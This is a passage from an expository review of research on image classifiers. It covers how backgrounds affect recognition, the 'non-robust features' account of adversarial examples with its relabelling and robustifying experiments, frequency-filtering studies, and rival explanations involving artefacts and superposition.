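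Models from families that had contributed nothing to the averaged distance still lost 13.3 points, compared with 15.4 for the contributors, so the result does not seem to come only from classifiers predicting their own mistakes. It may still be partly circular, because every successful distance depended on ImageNet's labels. People's own judgements of similarity might do better than WordNet or CLIP's text, but no one compared the distances with them.

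Even the successful distance predicts accuracy only on average. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance instead of falling. Most of the strongly harmful backgrounds were nature scenes, while rooms, roads and other human settings more often showed this reversed trend. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them.

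The effect of a particular background on a particular object is just as hard to predict from their names. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted vehicles and animals onto eight kinds of background and compared the accuracy of 20 classifiers with their accuracy on the same objects against plain grey. Accuracy on airplanes fell 51 points against buildings but only 4 against clouds. In COCO, the large collection of everyday photographs that supplied the pictures, 37% of airplane photographs contain a building and 31% contain clouds. Accuracy against the sea fell 21 points for trucks and 4 for trains, though the sea appears in about 2% of the photographs of either. These counts weaken the explanation that classifiers do better when an object is on its usual background, but they don't rule it out, because the classifiers learned mainly from ImageNet,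 where the proportions may differ.

The harm is still regular enough to measure. Li used one group of classifiers to find the hardest way to assign the eight backgrounds to the eight objects. On new photographs, 14 classifiers outside the group averaged 43.7% accuracy with that assignment, compared with 50.3% with random assignments. A table of measured pairs therefore carries over to other models and pictures, although nobody has a phrase that could replace it.

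This matters for testers who choose backgrounds by verbal association. *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (2022) builds a network of keywords, linking two when they describe the same image, and measures how closely a background is related to an object by the shortest path between their keywords. The WordNet result does not directly refute this measure, which is based on what appears together in pictures. But the airplane example suggests that testers should measure the harm a background does before assuming that it follows the association.

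### When the scene is good evidence

Backgrounds can mislead people in much the same way as they mislead classifiers. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) briefly showed people objects on scenes that fit them, such as a perfume bottle in a bathroom, and scenes that didn't, such as a pinecone in a bathroom. People named the fitting objects more accurately. Compared with a meaningless scrambled background, unfitting scenes clearly harmed recognition, but fitting scenes had no significant benefit.

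"Context" covers several cues for people too. Lauer and colleagues replaced the bathroom with a close-up of tiles and found only a marginal, non-significant effect on naming, though the brain's electrical responses to objects that didn't fit the background were similar to those for whole scenes. Colour alone had no effect on naming. An earlier paper, *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, reduced scenes to textures with the same overall statistics and also found no significant effect on naming.

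Whether the background helps can depend on the model. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA recognized 71% of objects with the scene masked out but 62% with the scene present. For InternVL, another vision-language model, the scene raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. "It uses the background" fits both models, so a listener could not tell from it whether the scene helps or hurts accuracy.

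The scene can also lead a model to report an object that is absent. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked vision-language models whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The difference in error between the two questions measures reliance on the scene, separately from a general tendency to answer "yes". Models that relied more on the scene by this measure also reported more absent objects in unedited photographs.

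Some pictures are harder to classify without the background. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) includes a photograph that CLIP correctly labelled "car" with a probability of 80%. CLIP labelled a tight crop of the same car "plug".

### An apple called a tennis ball

Alongside the car, Janouskova and colleagues showed a photograph of an apple that CLIP labelled "tennis ball" with a probability of 89%. When they cropped the picture tightly around the apple, CLIP labelled it "apple" with a probability of 99%. These probabilities depend partly on the short list of labels CLIP was given, which included some deliberate distractors.

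A plain explanation would be: "CLIP called the apple a tennis ball because of the background." If the sentence is true, a reader can predict that

- the same apple, at the same size, will usually get the label "apple" on other backgrounds;
- a different apple in the same spot will probably also get the label "tennis ball";
- "tennis ball" will still score well if somebody hides the apple and leaves the rest.

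The reader cannot predict which part of the scene has to change, whether the model would make the same error with a pear, which other scenes would cause it, or whether another model would make it. The reader also cannot tell from the sentence whether the apple left any trace inside the model. Bersch and colleagues studied a different network, a vision transformer that processes a picture in small patches, and found wrong answers for which many individual patches favoured the right class. "CLIP ignored the apple" would therefore be a stronger claim that needs separate evidence.

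Anyone who saw the photograph and the answer might write the plain sentence without running a test, and for many mistakes it would be wrong. Xiao and colleagues looked for original pictures that a network got wrong although it classified the object correctly on a random background, and for which the background alone produced the same wrong answer. These made up about 3% of the test pictures. The network was wrong on about 14% of them in all, so by this measure the background was the culprit in roughly a fifth of its mistakes. (Explainers can err in the other direction and describe an internal feature that responds to a background as one that responds to an animal.)

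The crop supports the sentence about the apple, but it is not a clean intervention test. It removes the scene but also makes the apple larger, and a small round object may look like a ball against any background. A better test would keep the apple's size and position fixed. The researcher would first cut out the apple and paste it back onto its original background, a control that Li also used. If the answer is no longer "tennis ball", the pasting itself has changed the result, and the test can't continue in this form. If the answer holds, the researcher would paste the apple onto many other backgrounds, since any single one might add a misleading cue. The explanation would gain support if the answers were mostly "apple" and lose it if they were mostly "tennis ball".

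A researcher who wanted to name a more specific cue than "the background", such as the colour of the ground, would have to change only that colour and rerun the test.

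## Non-robust features: the experiments that showed invisible patterns predict labels

Classifiers learn from visible cues, such as the field behind a cow or the fur on a cat, but also from patterns that people can't see. The evidence comes from research on adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image chosen to alter a model's prediction but too small for people to notice. A photograph of a dog looks unchanged after the right faint speckle is added, but an otherwise accurate network labels it "cat". Many researchers had attributed such errors to quirks of the network or a shortage of training data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the speckle contains patterns that predict "cat" in ordinary photographs.

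### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define the usefulness of a feature as its correlation with the label, the same quantity that enters the training loss:

E[y · f(x)].

As before, f(x) is the number the feature assigns to an image x, y is +1 or −1, and E is the average over images. On the standard scale, every feature has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so its usefulness can't exceed 1.

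Robust usefulness is what remains after somebody has tampered with every image in the worst permitted way:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ], with the minimum taken over all δ in Δ.

δ is a perturbation, a list of amounts to add to the pixels, and Δ is the set of perturbations the researchers allow. For each image, the minimum selects the perturbation that pushes f furthest away from the correct label. A feature is robust if the average over these perturbed images stays above zero. It is a useful, non-robust feature if its ordinary usefulness is clearly positive but its robust usefulness is negative, which means that perturbing the pixels can reverse its link with the label.

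Human perception affects the two formulas only through the choice of Δ. Researchers usually choose a Δ that allows only changes a person would overlook. A feature that is robust under one Δ may be non-robust under another that allows more changes.

### A cue spread over 10,000 pixels

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which such a feature arises. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is random noise with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. If 0 is mid-grey, the pixels are on average very slightly lighter than mid-grey in the first class and very slightly darker in the second.

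The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 pixels cancels most of the noise. The average still has a mean of 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time.

Shifting every pixel by 0.06 against the label moves the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the pictures in each class have exactly the statistics that the other class had before. The same classifier is then right in only about 0.1% of cases, although 0.06 is tiny compared with the noise in any one pixel.

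To calculate the two kinds of usefulness, we first have to put the average on the standard scale. Its average square is 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.001, so we divide by √0.001, or about 0.0316:

- usefulness = 0.03 / 0.0316 ≈ 0.95
- robust usefulness = (0.03 − 0.06) / 0.0316 ≈ −0.95

Tsipras and colleagues also give each picture one robust feature, which we can think of as a visible mark. It is a number that equals y with a probability of, say, 95% and −y otherwise. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a shift of 0.06 lowers that only to 0.84. A classifier using only the mark would be right 95% of the time, with or without tampering. Training for accuracy still favours the pixels, because they give 99.9% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this task gets at most 19% of the tampered pictures right. More training data would not help, because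 the conflict is in the task itself.

If the range from black to white covers six standard deviations of the noise, the two classes differ in brightness by 1% of that range. People would not notice this difference but could easily name it, as with the slightly brighter photographs mentioned earlier.

The pattern in the example no longer has a name if 5,000 of the pixels, chosen at random, are slightly darker in the class where the others are slightly lighter. A classifier that subtracts the values of those 5,000 pixels instead of adding them will get exactly the same results as before. People can't see this pattern and have no word for it, but a list of 10,000 plus and minus signs describes it completely, and anyone with a computer could use the list to sort new pictures.

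### Finding perturbations and training against them

Nobody has a list of the features in a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to study them indirectly. They found perturbations using projected gradient descent. This procedure calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss for a chosen target label, then changes all the pixels slightly to lower that loss. If the total change exceeds a set limit, the procedure scales it back. It repeats these steps 100 times.

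For CIFAR-10, the limit on the change was 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a change of this size, spread evenly across them, moves each by about 2 of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

The same procedure can make a network less fragile. Adversarial training looks for the perturbation that most increases the network's loss on each training picture, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed version. A non-robust feature is of little use to a network trained this way, because the perturbation breaks its link with the label before the loss is measured. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.3% to 90.8%, but raised its accuracy on perturbed pictures from 0% to 70.9%.

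### The robustified pictures

Does the fragility of normally trained networks come from the way they learn or from the pictures they learn from? To find out, Ilyas and colleagues kept normal training and changed the pictures, in these steps:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10.
2. Run a training picture, such as a ship, through this network, and record the activations in the layer just before the final scores. These are the features that the network combines to choose a label.
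3. Take another training picture at random, perhaps a frog, and adjust its pixels little by little until it produces nearly the same activations as the ship.
4. Label the result "ship".
5. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the results in the normal way.

The adjustment copies only the features of the ship that the adversarially trained network uses. Any other features in the result are left over from the frog, and because that starting picture was chosen at random, those features can't help the new network predict the label.

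As a control, they repeated all five steps with a normally trained network in step 1. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Perturbed, limit 0.25 | Perturbed, limit 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, original pictures | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Normal, robustified pictures | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
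| Normal, control pictures | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

A network that learned from the robustified pictures was much harder to fool, even though no one had trained it against perturbations. A network that learned from the control pictures was accurate but had no such protection. A robustified "ship" looked like a ship, while a control "ship" mostly still looked like the frog it started from. Even so, a network could learn to recognize ships from a set of these control pictures.

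Training on the robustified pictures protects a network much less well than adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between these pictures and ordinary photographs. At the 0.25 limit, the new network scored 62.5% on unseen robustified pictures but only about 48% on ordinary ones.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found a larger gap under stronger attacks. When attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while one trained on robustified pictures fell to 2.0%. To see what the weaker network had learned, they used its activations to make another set of pictures. These looked like their starting pictures, as the control pictures had. They conclude that the network had again relied on non-robust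 features, which the robustified pictures must still contain. So the procedure does not cleanly remove non-robust features, but it does show that changing only the pictures can make a normally trained network much less fragile.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

The best-known experiment goes the other way and tries to leave only non-robust features for a network to learn from. For every training picture, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

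1. Choose a new label for the picture, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. Perturb the picture, within the same small limit, until a normally trained network answers "cat".
3. Put the perturbed picture into a new training set with the label "cat".

To a person, the new set looks like the old one with the labels mixed up. For example, a dog is labelled "cat" and a truck "bird". In one version, the new labels were random. In the other, each label was replaced by the next one in the list, so every cat in CIFAR-10 became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". The researchers then trained a new network on each set and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

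They did the same with restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet categories into nine broad animal classes. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, next label in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 is the cleaner test because its classes are equal in size, so guessing would score 10%. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 categories behind the nine classes. If the test pictures keep those proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Training would not have pushed the new networks towards that answer, though, because random labels fall evenly on all the classes and the next-label rule labels every dog as something else.

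Other groups have repeated the experiment. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy with random labels on CIFAR-10 and 33.4% with the next-label rule. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues tried random labels on five collections of small medical images. Their new networks reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

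### Why the wrong labels teach the right answers

The pixel example shows how a network could learn to recognize cats from pictures of dogs, trucks and frogs labeled "cat". Suppose we give every picture a new label by tossing a coin and, where the new label differs from the old one, shift all the pixels by 0.06 towards the new label. The visible mark stays the same, so it is unrelated to the new labels, but the mean of the pixels is now 0.03 times the new label. A network trained on these pictures will learn to average the pixels, since nothing else helps. In an unaltered test picture, the mean is 0.03 times the correct label, so the same rule is right about 99.9% of the time.

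Only the perturbation connects the pictures with their new labels, so the new network must have learned from it. The network's high accuracy on ordinary photographs means that the faint pattern that makes the first network answer "cat" also occurs in real photographs of cats. If the perturbation had exploited an accidental flaw in the first network, the new network could have learned the flaw, but this would not have helped it with ordinary photographs.

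With the next-label rule, the network learns misleading associations from the visible features. In the pixel example, the new label would always be the opposite of the old one, so the mark would point to the wrong class under the new labels 95% of the time. The network would learn to average the pixels and to associate the mark with the opposite class. On ordinary test pictures, averaging the pixels would then push it towards the right answer, but the mark would push it towards the wrong one.

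The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. The network trained with the next-label rule assigned the correct label to 43.7% of ordinary photographs and the next label in the list to 16.2%. This was in effect a cue conflict, like the cat with elephant skin, except that one cue was invisible.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a version of the next-label set using an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under small perturbations. The perturbations in that set should therefore contain few non-robust features. A new network trained on it assigned the correct label to only 5.8% of ordinary photographs and the next label, such as "deer" for a cat, to 65.5%. It had learned from the visible content of the training images.

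Visible features may also have contributed to the 63.3% accuracy with random labels. A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly towards the new label, and a network could learn this shift from thousands of pictures. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations for random labels, accuracy was still 25.2%, well above chance. The accuracy under the next-label rule can't be explained this way, because a network that relied on visible features would mislabel the test pictures.

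The experiment does not measure how much of a normal network's 95.3% accuracy depends on non-robust features, because the 63.3% is what a network can achieve when it has little else to use. One way to estimate that share is to discourage networks from using such features, as adversarial training does, and compare their accuracy. In the medical study, adversarially trained networks scored 76.1% on tissue slides, compared with 88.6% for normally trained ones. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the slides, changed their contrast or degraded them in other ways, the adversarially trained networks did better, averaging 45.8% compared with 24.9%. Adversarial training may change more in a network than its choice of features, so these gaps are only a rough guide. They suggest that non-robust features help as long as new images closely match the training images.

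### Why a perturbation fools several networks

A perturbation made to cause errors in one network often causes errors in another, even if the second has a different design and was trained on different pictures. This effect, called transfer, would be surprising if every perturbation exploited a flaw that two networks would rarely share.

Shared features would explain why the same perturbation can mislead different networks. In the pixel task, every accurate classifier has to rely on the average of the pixels, so, as Tsipras and colleagues point out, shifting the pixels against the label will mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that networks trained on the same kind of photographs learn many of the same non-robust features, and that a perturbation that reverses one of these features affects every network that uses it.

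They tested a consequence of this idea on five network designs. A design that is good at picking up the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses should learn well from mislabelled pictures made with that ResNet-50, and its normally trained version should be easy to fool with the ResNet-50's perturbations. The perturbations did fool the designs that learned better from the mislabelled pictures more often. However, five designs are not many, and some may simply be better learners in general.

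Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network and do not transfer to others. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features may not be the only source of fragility.

### Photographs that look blank

Experiments with filtered photographs, which involve no perturbations, also indicate that invisible patterns can predict labels. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, some as wide as the picture and others only a couple of pixels wide. The wide waves, or low frequencies, carry gradual changes such as a bright sky above dark ground. The narrow waves, or high frequencies, carry fine detail. A high-pass filter removes the wide waves, and a low-pass filter removes the narrow ones.

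Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. With a high-pass filter, the photographs looked almost blank, yet a network chose the correct label out of 1,000 about half the time. With a low-pass filter, they looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%. Accuracy on unfiltered photographs was 76%.

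Yin and colleagues had to stretch the contrast of the nearly blank pictures so that readers could see the fine detail in them. The obstacle here is therefore at least partly human eyesight.

These networks had only filtered pictures to learn from, so the result shows that the fine detail contains information about the label, but not that an ordinary network uses it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) come closer to testing that in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, then split some test pictures into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They present eight pictures for which the network misclassified the low-frequency part, even though it looks almost the same as the original to a person. The network correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person can make out very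 little.

Wang and colleagues selected those eight pictures, so the examples show only that such cases exist. They also trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of pictures, then tested them on complete pictures. The low-frequency networks scored between 62% and 77%, and the high-frequency networks between 9% and 20%, hardly better than guessing. This doesn't contradict the 50% on ImageNet, because the networks in that experiment were both trained and tested on filtered pictures. A network trained only on fine detail may be unable to detect it in a complete picture.

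A more systematic check is to remove the fine detail from pictures and measure an ordinary network's accuracy on them. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network fell to 18.6% accuracy under a severe low-pass filter, while a network trained to depend mainly on low frequencies scored 78.3% on the same pictures. The filtered pictures therefore still contained plenty of information about the labels, but the normal network could not use it well. Reliance on fine detail also varies with the pictures. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that a CIFAR-10 network used both high and low frequencies, while a network for reading house numbers depended mostly on low ones.

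Networks can sometimes recognize a class from a small selection of an image's frequencies. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) kept only the frequencies that mattered most for each of ten ImageNet classes. With a tenth of the frequencies left, nearly all the networks tested still recognized a large share of the container ships. They also answered "container ship" for many pictures of other things put through the same filter, which suggests that those frequencies were enough to trigger the answer. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) extends the search to large datasets, starting with broad bands of frequencies and gradually narrowing them. The result is a list of frequencies for a class, which is exact but has no everyday name, like the list of plus and minus signs.

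"Fine detail" is not an accurate name for non-robust features in general, because normally trained networks are sensitive to small changes at all but the very lowest frequencies. This is why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, has failed as a defence. The perturbations that work against adversarially trained networks consist mainly of low frequencies. Yin and colleagues do think that non-robust features and fine detail are probably related, and perturbations for normally trained networks contain more fine detail than natural photographs do.

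Ilyas and colleagues base their view of explanations on the relabelling and robustifying experiments. They argue that if a model depends on non-robust features, nobody should expect an explanation of it to be "both human-meaningful and faithful".

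## What non-robust features are: data patterns, artefacts or side effects of the network

That argument depends on what non-robust features are. Ilyas and colleagues regard them as patterns in photographs. Other researchers suggest they are traces of how pictures are produced, side effects of how a network stores information, or small parts of things that people can see. More than one of these accounts may be right, and whether anyone could find a word for a feature depends on which account applies to it. People could learn to use a word for a pattern in photographs, if necessary with an instrument, but a word for something that exists only inside one network would not help them sort pictures.

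### Patterns in the data

The main evidence that non-robust features are real patterns in the data is the relabelling experiment, in which networks trained on perturbed images of dogs labelled "cat" recognized ordinary cats. In 2019 the online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine this result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports no failed replications. Two of the commenters, both initially sceptical, rebuilt the experiment independently.

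Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much visible features had contributed by training a classifier that could use only ten features, all simple enough to prove robust by calculation. After training on the pictures with random new labels, it was right on 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. This is a minimum, because more complicated robust features might also have contributed. After training on the pictures with the next label in the list, it scored 6.8%, so there was no sign that visible features had helped in that version.

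Nakkiran, the other sceptic, looked for perturbations that would make one network give a chosen wrong answer while ten others, trained the same way from different starting weights, still gave the right one. These perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary perturbations fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. A new network also learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbations, getting 2.5% of ordinary photographs right after training on a next-label set made with them, compared with 23.7% when the set was made with ordinary perturbations.

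A network can be fragile even when the data contain no brittle pattern. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule could have withstood changes almost large enough to turn black into mid-grey. But the network had memorized the wrong labels, and a change about a hundredth of that size fooled it on nearly every test picture. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

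In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that repairing such flaws will not remove all fragility, because other perturbations exploit useful features. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their view of transfer, because other networks learn nothing from perturbations that do not fool them.

Nakkiran raises a harder objection, that the definition is vacuous. Nakkiran argues that every dataset has non-robust features in this sense, and that one can construct a non-robust feature that matches any robust one on all ordinary data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), also by Goh, describes a "contaminated" feature, in which a useful, robust feature is mixed with a brittle, useless one. The mixture may count as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part predicts anything.

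Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that their experiment rules it out. A perturbation would flip only the useless part of a contaminated feature. In the next-label set, the robust part would then be paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on that set would fail on ordinary photographs. The networks did much better than chance, so some brittle feature must have been predictive on its own. Goh's other example, an "ensemble" of many weak features that are useful together, is a better candidate for such a feature. The 10,000 faintly lighter or darker pixels were a feature of this kind.

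Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from an earlier network's ordinary mistakes. This suggests that the perturbed pictures only pass on what the earlier network had learned. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but reply that the knowledge passed on must work on real photographs. If a moderately accurate network calls a horse on grass a "frog", a new network can learn from this mistake that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

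### Patterns that matter only for some kinds of training

All these experiments trained networks with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same features help under other kinds of training. They made robustified pictures and control pictures by the 2019 procedure, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that don't use labels: matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same kind of classifier on a network trained on ordinary pictures.

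On a reduced version of ImageNet, the ratio was 0.88 for robust features and 0.65 for non-robust ones when the networks learned from labels, and 0.86 and 0.14 when they learned by removing noise. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four kinds of training was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Perturbations also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features.

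This conclusion assumes that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. But a control picture might contain a faint "ship" pattern on top of a visible frog. Training with labels teaches the network to use the faint pattern, because the frog doesn't help predict the label. For filling in a missing patch, the frog is far more useful. The low ratios may therefore show only that the pattern is faint. The pattern can still be a real property of ship photographs, though it is useful mainly for separating these particular classes.

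Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether a perturbation uses such a pattern or exploits a flaw in one network. They train four more copies of the network from different starting weights, average the copies' answers, and measure how far the perturbation moves that average. They then divide this shift by the usual distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' answers as much as replacing the dog with a real cat would, and a score near 0 means it hardly changes them.

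Both kinds occurred on CIFAR-10, in proportions that depended on the strength of the attack. When each colour value could change by at most 1 of 255 steps, 64.3% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. So weak attacks often exploit flaws in one network, and stronger ones mostly use something that the copies share.

Changing the training method can also reduce one of the two kinds of weakness while leaving the other the same. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. It cut the share of low-scoring perturbations at 1 step from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to move the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

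The measure assumes that whatever the copies share comes from the data, but copies with the same design and training might also share an artefact or a side effect.

### Artefacts

A pattern can predict something reliably without being a property of it. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that researchers have tried to sort non-robust features into signal and noise and have overlooked a third category, artefacts, which are patterns introduced by recording or analysing data. For example, a viewer can use a lens flare in a photograph to judge the position and strength of the light source, but the flare's shape and colours depend on the lens as much as on the light.

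Artefacts can also come from mathematics. A sum of smooth waves can closely approximate a signal that jumps from low to high, but it overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes this overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, closer to the jump but never removes it. People who recognise the overshoot can use it to locate the jump, but it misleads others about the signal's height.

Neural networks produce artefacts too. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures, often near the edges of objects. Researchers traced the patterns to the step size of an operation that enlarges the picture, which let them replace the operation. Buckner thinks classifiers may contain similar by-products of their own processing.

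Buckner says this is possible but does not show that the features in the 2019 experiments are artefacts. Those experiments can't rule it out, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. If photographs of cats had more often been taken with one kind of camera or saved with one kind of file compression, the traces it left would predict "cat" in both sets. Some traces of this sort do exist, since networks can use the marks left by resizing to tell which dataset a picture came from.

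The fact that people can't see a pattern is no evidence that it is an artefact. Buckner points out that many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and that a bird's feathers may look drab to us but vivid to another bird. Artefacts also aren't always defects. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, which are artefacts of the camera lens.

To tell the difference, Buckner recommends tracing each kind of feature to the design choices that produce it, checking whether it appears under very different methods, and intervening to see what changes. On one forest cycling route, flickering sunlight regularly gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the forest. A comparable test for image features would be to photograph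 the same cats and dogs with different cameras and file formats. A pattern that depended on the camera rather than the animal would be an artefact.

The results of Li and colleagues are a partial version of the second check, and non-robust features did badly on it. However, features would also do badly if they were simply faint.

The "riddle" in Buckner's title is a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also "grue", which Goodman defined as green before some future date or blue after it. People expect the next emeralds to be green, not grue, but the best reason Goodman could find was that they have always used the word "green". W. V. Quine answered that evolution has tuned people to notice similarities that are useful for prediction. Buckner observes that this doesn't show that stranger predicates must fail. Non-robust features are strange predicates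 that do carry over to new photographs, so strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject a word for such a feature.

### Interference between crowded features

Another explanation is that non-robust features come from the network itself. A layer of a network describes each picture with a list of numbers of fixed length, say 500, so each picture is a point in a space with 500 dimensions. Researchers often think of each feature the network has learned, such as "whiskers" or "grass", as a direction in that space. The space has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, just as a plane has room for only two. A network may need to keep track of many more features than that, which it can do by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This arrangement is called superposition.

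The price is interference. If two directions overlap, activating one feature makes the other seem slightly active as well. When the network measures the feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i,

where aᵢ is how active feature i is, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between the two directions, which is 0 for a right angle.

Suppose that 1,000 other features overlap with "cat" by 0.05 each. In an ordinary picture, perhaps five of them are fully active, with a value of 1. Together they add 0.25 to the "cat" reading, which the network can learn to ignore. But an attacker who activates all 1,000 at only 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real cat would. The perturbation would look like noise because it would mix traces of hundreds of features unrelated to cats or to one another.

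*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The experiments controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

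Nobody can directly count the features in a real network. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoders did better on adversarially trained ResNet-18s than on a normally trained one, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition. Perturbed pictures also activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary pictures in the last stage of the network. Both results are indirect, and since no one can yet turn superposition up or down in a real network, Gorton and Lewis can't say how much of a network's fragility it causes.

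In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) make more precise predictions. For a small artificial task, they calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between directions. The perturbations that an attack found pointed almost the same way as the calculated one, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

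They also offer a different explanation of transfer. If certain inputs tend to occur together, separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways and have the same weak points. In their artificial task, 5% of the perturbations transferred when the inputs were unrelated, and 98% did when the inputs were strongly related. A perturbation that fools several networks therefore does not prove that the pictures contain a brittle pattern. The same doubt applies to the measure Crawford and colleagues use.

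The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. In one example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Without a narrow layer, strong penalties on large weights, a common training technique, raised the correlation to 0.79 because the network then used fewer of its dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

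This account conflicts with the first on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues hold that brittleness depends on how the feature responds to pixels, once the allowed changes are fixed. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network stores the feature. In their account, the same feature could be robust if stored at right angles to the directions that matter for the network's decision, or brittle if stored in a way that interferes with those directions.

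Interference alone does not obviously explain the relabelling experiment. If a perturbation only exploited interference inside the first network, a new network trained on perturbed images should not learn to recognize ordinary cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

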